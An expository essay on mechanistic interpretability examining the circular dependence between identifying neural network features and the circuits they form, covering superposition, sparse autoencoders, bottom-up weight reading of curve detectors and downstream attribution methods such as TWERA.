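# Circularity in Identifying Neural Network Features from Their Circuits

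## What features and circuits are, and where the circularity lies

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers describe what happens inside a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is, roughly, a property that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. A circuit is a part of the network's computation drawn as a graph, with features as the nodes and the causal connections between them as the edges. Researchers often decide what a feature is by looking at the circuit around it, and they usually describe a circuit by listing its features, so each notion seems to need the other first. How much this circularity matters depends on what else constrains the descriptions, which varies considerably between methods.

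### Neurons, directions and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and for each input, every neuron has a single number called its activation. To compute an activation, the network multiplies the activations of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Layers nearer the input are called upstream, and layers nearer the output are called downstream.

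A layer's activations form a list of numbers, so we can treat them as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. If three neurons have the activations (2, 0, 1), the activation along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A single neuron is also a direction, with a 1 in its position and zeros elsewhere.

Directions matter because neurons are often poor units of explanation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and argues that the three have no subtle look in common. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers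 call such neurons polysemantic. Their connections are hard to interpret because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but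 rare features are seldom active at the same time. Large layers have far more room than this suggests, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Something similar seems to happen in InceptionV1. One layer has a car neuron that detects windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. For large language models, though, superposition is still a hypothesis. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that neurons can become polysemantic even when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

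If features overlap, researchers need a way to separate them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. That is, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where h is the list of activations, each d is a dictionary entry and nearly all the coefficients z are zero. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer language model. According to Anthropic's short summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 entries.

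### Five meanings of "feature"

The field has no agreed definition of a feature. The loosest one comes from the glossary of *Zoom In*, which defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that gives each input one number. This definition does not refer to circuits, but it is too broad. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" look like features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features, yet all four are functions of the input. Some researchers accept a broad definition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count any subspace of a layer's representation as a feature and say that further evidence is needed to determine whether a given one means anything.

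Under a stricter definition, a feature is an interpretable property of the input, one that a person could name. This definition does not refer to circuits either. It excludes properties that a network uses but people do not yet understand, and Elhage and colleagues think it is a mistake to exclude them. Their example is AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes and might well rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has described.

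Elhage and colleagues themselves used a different working definition, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many capable vision networks. They concede that this definition is "slightly circular", and one circularity in it does not involve circuits. To check that a neuron is dedicated to one property, one must already be able to tell one property from a mixture of two, which is what a definition of "feature" was supposed to make possible.

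Since SAEs became common, many researchers have used "feature" to mean a dictionary entry. This definition doesn't refer to circuits, and applying it only requires training an SAE and reading off its directions. But the entries depend on the SAE as well as the network, and a larger dictionary gives different ones. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, notes that a large enough dictionary could hold a separate entry for every example in the data. That dictionary would list all the examples without explaining anything.

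The last definition treats a feature as a computational primitive, one of the variables that the network's own algorithm uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which capture statistical patterns in the activation values, from features of the model, which the network's later computations use. To make the second idea precise, the essay proposes choosing the features that give the whole network the simplest possible causal graph, with features as its nodes, so the definition of a feature now includes a circuit.

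There is a good reason to want this definition despite the trouble it causes. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives the example of a loop counter, a variable that goes up by one each time a program's loop runs. The counter corresponds to nothing one could point to in the input or output, so understanding it requires understanding the program. If networks contain variables like that, a search for nameable properties of the input will miss or mislabel them.

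Some of these disagreements arise because people use "feature" for two things that philosophers routinely distinguish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls them the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the physical carrier, here a neuron or a direction, and the content is what it represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Weights connect vehicles, so one can draw the graph without knowing what any node represents, but the graph explains little until someone works that out. Researchers can also be uncertain about one and not the other. They can identify the cat-and-car neuron but are unsure how to describe its content. With superposition, they may be fairly sure that a layer represents cars but not know along which direction.

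### Three ways of going round in a circle

The problem already appears in *Zoom In*, the essay that set the terms for most later work. It describes a circuit as "a set of features, and the weighted edges that go between them". Read strictly, its definitions are not circular. The glossary allows any neuron or direction as a node, and it defines the strength of an edge as the weight matrix between two layers multiplied by the upstream direction on one side and the downstream direction on the other. This formula works for any pair of directions.

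But only some pairs of directions are worth studying. Olah and colleagues claim that some directions are meaningful, and that the weights become meaningful too once we know which features they connect. Useful circuits therefore depend on features. Identifying features can also depend on circuits. Of the seven arguments Olah and colleagues give that certain neurons detect curves, three rely on circuits: how the network builds the detectors, which later features use them, and whether hand-set weights can reproduce them. The other four use images and don't require a circuit.

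It helps to separate three problems here, since a cure for one may leave the others untouched.

Definitional circularity arises when "feature" is defined through circuits and "circuit" through features. Suppose a feature is defined only as a node in a circuit, and a circuit only as a graph of features. These definitions don't determine whether a random direction in some layer is a feature. If we assume it is, a graph containing it can be a circuit, which confirms the assumption. Assuming it isn't a feature is equally consistent, because then no graph containing it is a circuit.

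One way to avoid the circularity is to define circuits without features. According to *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), later work widened the term to cover connections between components of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Barez and colleagues likewise allow the nodes to be either components or features. A component such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, is part of the network's design, so researchers don't have to discover it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* considers the more radical idea that circuits are the primary objects and features are a residue circuits sometimes leave. Both approaches remove the circularity from the definitions, but they don't give researchers a list of features.

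Procedural circularity arises in that search because finding the features requires the circuits, and finding the circuits requires the features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* gives a small example. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries trained on this layer will assign one entry to each kind of object, because then only one entry is active at a time. Separate entries for blue, red, square and circle would be closer to how the network uses the information, but two would be active for every object, which the SAE's training penalises.

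An obvious way to choose between sets of features is to compare the circuits they form with the next layer. Suppose that layer has one neuron for red things and one for square things. With entries for colour and shape, the graph needs only two excitatory edges, from "red" to the first neuron and from "square" to the second. With entries for whole objects, it needs four, because red squares and red circles must both excite the first neuron, and red squares and blue squares the second. Colour and shape therefore give the simpler circuit, but this comparison assumes that the two downstream neurons are sensible units. If the next layer is also in superposition, its features must be identified too, and the same argument sends the researcher to the layer after that. The essay notes a related problem, which it calls "a bit of a chicken-and-egg situation". Researchers could guess how the network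 organises its computation and decompose the activations accordingly, but the favoured way to learn about that organisation is to decompose the activations first.

Evidential circularity can remain even after someone has fixed the definitions and found the carriers. It arises when researchers use the labels of neighbouring features to justify a feature's label, and use that label to justify the neighbours' labels. Suppose a researcher studies the weights of an image network without looking at any images, and finds that neuron P strongly excites neuron Q. The researcher labels Q "car" because a wheel detector feeds it, and labels P "wheel" because a car detector uses it. The labels "petal" and "flower" would fit the connection equally well.

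No one works exactly this way, but milder versions are common. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers distinguished two features that both looked like "green" by reading the descriptions of the features downstream, though they also checked the result against the model's answers. Such checks are not universal. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* observes that automated methods label features from the texts that activate them, often without any intervention (deliberately changing an activation or weight to see the effect).

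### When a circle does harm

Mutual dependence is not a fault in itself. In simultaneous equations, each unknown can depend on the other, and there may be many solutions, one, or none. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x − 1 hold for every value of x, as long as y is one less. The equations x = 10 − y and y = x + 2 hold only when x = 4 and y = 6. The equations x = y + 1 and y = x + 1 have no solution, so at least one of them must be wrong.

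Circularity between features and circuits is harmful when, as in the first pair, any answer for one part would pass given a suitable answer for the other. It is harmless when the parts constrain each other enough to rule out most answers, and when they could turn out to conflict. In the wheel and car example, images help the researcher test the labels. Pixels are anchors, as are a language model's input and output words, because their meaning is fixed without reference to internal features. If pictures of wheels don't activate neuron P, that is evidence against the label "wheel", however well it fits with the label on Q. Interventions add a further constraint. Olah and colleagues remark that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. Such a prediction can fail.

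However, anchors at the two ends of a network do not always determine the features between them. A network with no nonlinear function might have a middle layer h = Ax and an output y = Bh. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹. The middle layer becomes Mh, whose coordinates can be mixtures of the original ones, but every input still gives the same output because M⁻¹ undoes M. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to show why the individual coordinates of a word embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word, have no special significance. Each choice of M gives a different set of candidate features, with upstream and downstream edges that match it perfectly, so a researcher who checked only whether the features and edges agreed would accept every set.

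Choosing among equivalent descriptions of a network requires a further constraint. A ReLU on each neuron narrows the choice considerably because it acts on each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons or scaling each by a positive number still leaves an equivalent network, but mixing them generally does not. Elhage and colleagues call the neurons of such a layer a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons without guaranteeing it. Other methods impose a constraint such as sparsity or the simplicity of the whole graph, so the quality of their answer depends on how good that constraint is.

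Features are identifiable if the evidence and assumptions allow only one answer, up to stated equivalences. Joshi and colleagues describe identifiability using equivalence classes, which are groups of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. How much harm circularity does depends on how the hypotheses in a class differ. It is harmless if they differ only in the order and scale of the features, but if they include every mixture of the features, there is no basis for calling any particular one a feature.

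Demanding a single answer in every case would be too strict. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and argue that different ones may serve different purposes, as descriptions in terms of cells and of organs do in biology. For the red and blue shapes, a list of four kinds of object might suit someone who monitors what the network has detected, while colour and shape would suit someone who wants to know how the next layer uses that information. The circularity is not harmful if a researcher can defend both descriptions and still reject an arbitrary mixture of them.

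## Identifying a feature from the inputs and weights that produce it

One way to avoid the circularity is to define features layer by layer, starting at the input. An image classifier receives pixels, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The meanings of these inputs are already fixed. Each first-layer feature is a function of the inputs, and we can read that function off the weights. Each second-layer feature is a function of the first-layer features already defined, and the same goes for every later layer. On this bottom-up account, each definition refers only to the input or to features in earlier layers, so the definitions never form a circle.

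Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, suggested starting with the first layer. Weights generally make sense only once we understand the neurons they connect, but first-layer weights are "contextualized automatically" because, in an image classifier, they connect directly to the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Researchers can therefore display them as small images, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) note in *Visualizing Weights*.

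### A two-layer example

Suppose an image consists of three pixels in a row, with brightness a, b and c, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first layer has two neurons:

u = ReLU(b − a)

v = ReLU(b − c)

The weights of u on the three pixels are −1, 1 and 0, so it is active when the middle pixel is brighter than the left one. The weights of v are 0, 1 and −1, so it is active when the middle pixel is brighter than the right one. The second layer has one neuron, which adds u and v and subtracts a constant:

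w = ReLU(u + v − 1)

Four images show how it behaves.

| Image (a, b, c) | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A white pixel between two black ones activates w, while an edge or a uniform strip does not, so "bright spot" seems a reasonable label. We can define w without that label by substituting the definitions of u and v, which gives ReLU(ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(b − c) − 1). For brightness between 0 and 1, this simplifies to ReLU(2b − a − c − 1). The formula contains only pixel values, so it doesn't depend on what we called u and v or on what a third layer might do with w.

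The label "bright spot" doesn't always match the formula, because it leaves out the threshold. In the last image, the middle pixel is brighter than both neighbours, but the contrast is too low to activate w.

Researchers can read circuits in language models in much the same way, at least if training has made the circuits simple enough. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first layer combine the embeddings of the tokens that contain an opening mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects a quotation mark. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it distinguishes the two.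 An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

In a second circuit, the model estimates how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and make the model choose the wrong closing brackets. Long lists did cause this error, which is good evidence that they had read the weights correctly.

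### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The most thorough attempt to explain a feature from its inputs and weights is work from 2020 and 2021 on ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves at a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The seven arguments from Olah and colleagues mentioned earlier are about these neurons.

Four of the arguments can be made without analyzing the circuit. When the researchers adjusted an image's pixels to make a neuron as active as possible, they reliably got a curve. When they collected the photographs that activated a neuron most strongly, they found curves at the expected orientation, and the photographs that activated it moderately mostly showed flawed or slightly rotated curves. They also drew artificial curves and found that straight lines and sharp corners produced no strong response. Finally, they rotated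 photographs and saw one detector's activation fall as the next one's rose. The first method uses the upstream weights to compute which pixels to change, but nobody has to interpret those weights.

The remaining arguments depend on circuits. The fifth is that one can read from the weights a method for detecting curves. The sixth concerns the later features that use the detectors, such as those for circles and spirals, so it belongs to the approach that identifies a feature from its effects. The seventh is that the researchers could build working curve detectors by hand.

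Reading the weights is easier in InceptionV1 than in many networks because it is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons is a grid of weights, here 5 × 5, one for each relative position. The layer before the curve detectors contains simpler, early curve detectors. Between an early detector and a full one with the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve across the grid, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore becomes active when suitable short pieces of curve appear at each point along a longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern rotates with the full detector's orientation.

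This reading depends on knowing what the early neurons detect. Otherwise, a curved row of positive weights only shows that the later neuron adds up copies of something along an arc. A strict bottom-up account would define the early detectors from the layer below, and so on down to the pixels. In practice, the researchers used images to label the neurons at both ends of a connection, then checked whether the weights made sense. Voss and colleagues compare the images that most activate a neuron to the variable names that someone reverse engineering a program has to invent before the instructions become readable. Labeling the neurons first departs from the strict account, but I think it makes the evidence stronger, because the weights could have formed a straight line or no pattern at all, which would have counted against the labels.

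The handwritten circuit tested the whole chain. In Rohin Shah's summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, filters for small striped patches are combined into simple line detectors, which are combined into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and line and early curve detectors together form the full curve detectors. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network to follow this plan without looking at the original weights. According to Olah, a short Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Shah puts the total at about 50,000 parameters. Many of the neurons are rotated copies of each other, which reduces the amount to understand by a factor of about 50.

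Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then compared the artificial curve detectors with the natural ones on drawn curves. Their activations were approximately the same over a range of radii and orientations, but the artificial detectors lacked the natural ones' robustness to colours and textures. The experiment shows that the proposed method is enough to detect drawn curves, and it doesn't rely on anyone's labels because it compares activations on the same images. It doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses only this method, since the natural detectors' robustness presumably comes from connections that the handwritten version left out.

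It is also unclear how far this success extends. Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of the neurons in the early layers. Later layers are further from the pixels, and more of their neurons have several meanings.

### Neurons with several meanings

A weight between two polysemantic neurons is a single number, so we cannot tell from it alone which of the possible connections between their meanings the network uses. If each neuron has five meanings, there are 25 possible connections. Other weights can help, but only if we already know how the upstream layer represents each property.

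Suppose one upstream neuron is active for both cats and cars, and a second is active only for cats. A downstream neuron has a weight of +1 on the first and −1 on the second. A cat gives 1 − 1 = 0 and a car gives 1 − 0 = 1, so the downstream neuron responds only to cars, although we would expect it to respond to both if we looked only at the +1 weight. We can work this out because we know that a cat produces the upstream activations (1, 1) and a car produces (1, 0). In a real network, we would have to discover those patterns first.

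Even in InceptionV1, researchers had to work around this problem. Some of its layers compress the information into far fewer neurons, which are often polysemantic. Voss and colleagues skip these layers by multiplying the weights on either side of them and ignoring the nonlinear function in between. The result can be misleading. Suppose fine texture on the left of an image excites one intermediate neuron with a weight of +1 and inhibits another with −1, and a boundary detector adds up the two. The multiplied weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the texture appears to have no effect. But the ReLU replaces the inhibited neuron's negative total with zero, so the texture does excite the boundary detector. Voss and colleagues found a cancellation of this kind in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

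In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how often a single weight in a language model has a simple explanation. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked another language model to write a short rule describing those places. The weight passed if, on new text, restoring it only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Among nonzero weights, 15% and 9.6% passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as one of them and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model.

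These rules avoid circularity because they refer to tokens, but almost no weights in ordinary models have such a rule. Sparse training helps, although most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models lacked one too. It also takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense models of comparable quality, but they have not managed to scale the approach beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable.

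Another option is to separate a neuron's meanings in an existing model. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, search near a neuron's list of weights for directions that strongly affect a few words in the vocabulary and barely affect the rest. After finding one, they exclude its words and search again. To check a direction, they had a language model write some texts that matched its description and others that did not. The matching texts activated the neuron significantly more for 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33% to 49% for directions taken from SAEs. The method anchors each meaning to words and needs no text to find it. But it assumes that a genuine meaning involves only a few words, which may not hold for features that track grammar or the structure of a document. (Researchers have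 also tried to decompose the weights of whole networks, a way of choosing features and circuits together.)

### Small weights

Olah and colleagues acknowledge that the curve detectors have many smaller incoming weights whose role they do not understand. Together, these weights can have a large effect. If a neuron has a thousand inputs with an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.01 each, they contribute 10 in total, ten times as much as one such input with a weight of 1. If the signs of the weights are random, the total will typically have a magnitude of only about 0.3. Finding out which case applies requires examining the small weights. Voss and colleagues generally studied the largest weights and said they did not know how much the others mattered.

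In language models, a weight's size is an even poorer guide to its importance. When features share neurons, some are connected only because they overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider these accidental connections a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general, rather than on one particular text. A 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread measured how the effective weights between features affect a trained transformer's performance, and found both helpful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes. A researcher who draws a circuit from the largest weights will therefore include some accidental connections and miss some that the model needs.

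### Labels as abbreviations

Even if we understood the role of every weight, the formulas would be too long to read. If each feature takes input from 100 features in the previous layer, and each first-layer feature takes input from 100 pixels, a fifth-layer feature written out in pixels has 100⁵, or ten billion, terms, many of them repeated. This formula is exact and isn't circular. We can shorten it by naming the intermediate results, as we did with u and v, which is harmless as long as u means exactly ReLU(b − a). But people can't keep thousands of such definitions in mind, so they replace them with labels like "bright spot", which are only approximate.

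Errors in these labels can spread to later layers. Suppose we add a third-layer neuron, x = ReLU(1 − w), to the example. Given the label on w, we would naturally label x "no bright spot". For the image (0.5, 1, 0.5), we would then expect x to be 0, because the middle pixel is clearly brighter than its neighbours, but w is 0 and x is 1. Our prediction is wrong even though we read the weight between w and x correctly, because the label on w was slightly wrong. If each layer's labels introduced independent errors on 5% of inputs, a description ten layers up would be free of errors on about 60% of them (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6). This is only a rough illustration, because errors in a real network are not independent, and some may cancel when a neuron adds up many inputs.

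In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) deliberately use the labels of earlier features in a language model to label later ones. Their method uses transcoders, separate networks trained to reproduce the output of a layer of neurons using only a few active features at a time. For each feature, the researchers first compare its incoming weights with the embedding of every token and keep the tokens that stand out. They then add tokens from the labels of earlier features with unusually strong connections to it. Finally, they run the model on these candidate tokens and discard any that do not activate the feature.

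The last step limits the accumulation of errors because it compares each label with the input again before later layers use it. But it can only remove tokens. If an earlier label leaves out a relevant token, that token can enter a later feature's label only through another feature or through the direct comparison with the embeddings.

The method produced a validated label for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The labels were about as good as those from methods based on the texts that activate a feature, or better, except that they more often left out some of what the feature responded to. Most failures involved features that depend on context. In the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, few features respond to a particular token wherever it occurs.

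Skipping the intermediate labels doesn't solve this. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared SAE features at every depth directly with the embeddings of input tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of features that matched a coherent group of tokens was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The exact shares depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose, but the decline is steep enough that the choice hardly matters. Features in the later layers presumably combine information from several tokens, and we need the intermediate labels to describe those combinations.

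The length at which a formula becomes unreadable also depends on the reader. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra read small networks from their raw weights alone. Later experiments reproduced this for game-playing networks, with both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. For larger language models, the demonstration relied on code and repeated testing, and critics have questioned how much the raw weights add when predicting the effect of an edit. An AI system that can handle longer formulas needs fewer approximate labels, but it still has to decide which directions to describe.

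### Which circularities remain

The bottom-up account removes definitional circularity, because we can define any neuron or direction from the input without using the word "feature" or "circuit". But this works equally well for every direction. In the three-pixel example, 0.6u + 0.8v is as much a function of the pixels as u or v. If every direction counts as a feature, we are back to the very broad definition in *Zoom In*, and if only some do, the account needs a further criterion.

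It also removes evidential circularity, provided that labels only support labels further downstream. The label on w then rests on the labels on u and v, which rest on the pixels, and no upstream label depends on the label on w. Researchers don't always follow this rule. The sixth argument about curve detectors uses later features, such as circles, as evidence, and the labels on those features may in turn depend on the curve labels. This circularity does little harm because the image experiments independently support the label "curve". A purely bottom-up argument has a different weakness, which is that errors can accumulate across layers. The remedy is similar, and consists of checking the labels against real inputs at each layer.

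Procedural circularity remains wherever single neurons are the wrong units. The team that studied InceptionV1 could start with neurons and set aside any that turned out to be polysemantic. For language models, Golimblevskaia and colleagues took their features from existing transcoders, and Liu and Deng took theirs from existing SAEs. If a transcoder or SAE picks out the wrong direction, the bottom-up method will correctly describe what that direction computes but won't show that the network never uses it as a unit. Starting from well-chosen first-layer features doesn't solve this. The incoming weights determine what every mixture of second-layer neurons computes, but which mixtures matter to the network depends on what the later layers do with them.

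## Identifying a feature from what it affects downstream

If the later layers determine which mixtures of neurons matter, it makes sense to identify a feature by what it changes in those layers. Researchers usually start with the input instead. They collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, called its activating examples, and look for what the texts have in common. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that displays these examples beside each feature in a circuit, and users rely on them to label the features.

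Activating examples can mislead because a feature in an SAE or transcoder has two separate parts. Its encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder is the direction it then adds to the network's activations. Activating examples depend only on the encoder. In principle, two features could have identical encoders and opposite decoders. Every text would then activate them equally, although one would make a word more likely and the other less likely.

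Real cases are less extreme. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but whose main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that makes a model output words about reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared descriptions based on activating examples with descriptions based on output words for 100 SAE features. The two descriptions matched in 41% of cases, differed but fitted together in 46%, and had no clear relation in 13%. These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the comparison included only descriptions that had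 passed tests on both inputs and outputs.

### Measuring downstream connections

The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers at each position in the text to which every layer adds its output. A feature's decoder is the list of numbers it writes to this stream, and a later feature's encoder is the list of weights it uses to read from it. To get the virtual weight between the two features, we multiply these lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the first feature's decoder is (1, 0, 2) and the second's encoder is (0.5, 3, 0.25), the virtual weight is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1. When the first feature has an activation of 3, it adds 3 × 1 = 3 to the total that determines whether the second becomes active.

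Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use such weights to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Their features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the likely output tokens and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from a source s to a target t is

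A = aₛ × w,

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the virtual weight plus any effect that attention heads carry from one position to another. The researchers hold the attention patterns (how much each head copies from each position) fixed at their values for that prompt. This makes the effects additive, so a feature's incoming edges sum to its total input. The full graph can have millions of edges, but removing the least influential nodes typically shrinks it tenfold at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.

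In one prompt, the researchers ask a model to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the model answers "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each of which responds to different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers treat them as a unit, called a supernode. They group features that have similar roles on the prompt, even if the features' activating examples differ.

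Attribution graphs apply to one prompt at a time. Virtual weights apply to every prompt, but they include the accidental connections between overlapping features, which can be large even when the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA = V × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

V is the virtual weight, aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation where the target is active, with more weight given to places where the target's activation is stronger.

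Suppose all activations are 0 or 1. A source has a virtual weight of 2 on feature P but is active in only 1% of the places where P is active, so its TWERA is 0.02. Its virtual weight on feature Q is 0.4, but it is active in 75% of the places where Q is active, so its TWERA there is 0.3. Q is therefore the more important target in practice, even though P has the larger virtual weight.

TWERA has flaws of its own. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with tiny virtual weights score highly because the features are so often active together. TWERA can also underrate inhibition. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together and their TWERA is zero, even though the effect can be important. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer.

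Both TWERA and attribution graphs also leave out a feature's influence on attention patterns. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question, the attribution graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified B as correct. Further experiments found three "correct answer" features that were crucial, probably because they directed attention to the right option. Liu and Deng found a population of SAE features that specialize in steering the next layer's attention. A list of downstream features would miss the main effect of any of these features.

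### Two features for "green"

In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tested whether downstream connections can distinguish features that otherwise look alike. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features, A and B, in similar middle layers. Both activated on examples about the colour green in computer code, and both directly promoted output tokens related to green. But inhibiting B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting A left it unchanged.

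The features with the highest TWERA scores suggested why. Feature A fed into features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages, including one that predicts the next digits of a code. Feature B fed into features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". If A concerns green as a hex code, inhibiting it should affect the answer when that answer is a hex code, so the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

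This is good evidence because the downstream labels led to a prediction about a new prompt, and the prediction could have failed. It would be stronger if the researchers also reported the effect of inhibiting B on the hex prompt. If inhibiting B also changed the answer there, B would be a general feature for green that the model uses in both tasks, and it would need a broader label.

To see whether the approach generalizes, Goel, Kauvar and Turner collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting just one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one, and varied the information it received. The score was the normalized rank of the correct feature:

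(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

The score is 0 when the correct feature is ranked first and 1 when it is ranked last. A random order puts the correct feature in the middle on average, so chance is 0.5 for any group size. The last column below converts each score to the equivalent average place in a group of five.

| Information about each feature | Normalized rank | Place out of five |
|---|---|---|
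| Activating examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Examples and promoted output tokens | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |
| Random order | 0.5 | 3.0 |

Downstream features helped, but the correct feature often still didn't rank first. The sample is very small. The researchers repeated each ranking with the features in different orders, which reduces the effect of order but doesn't add new groups. If each group counts equally, moving the correct feature from last place to first in a single group would lower the average by 0.1, which is about the difference between the first and fourth rows.

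The researchers chose groups of features that had similar activating examples and promoted similar tokens, so it isn't surprising that this information was of little use. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often downstream features would help with features chosen at random. It also doesn't show why they helped. TWERA favours features that are active on the same texts as the candidate, so their labels may partly serve as extra information about when the candidate is active. A useful comparison would have been a list of features that are often active alongside the candidate, chosen without using the virtual weights.

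### When the downstream labels are wrong

The label "green as a hex code" for feature A depends on the labels of the features that A affects, and those labels come from the downstream features' own activating examples and promoted tokens. But activating examples can be misleading, which was the reason for looking downstream. If they can't distinguish two features for green, they may also fail to distinguish a feature that predicts hex digits from one that only recognizes them.

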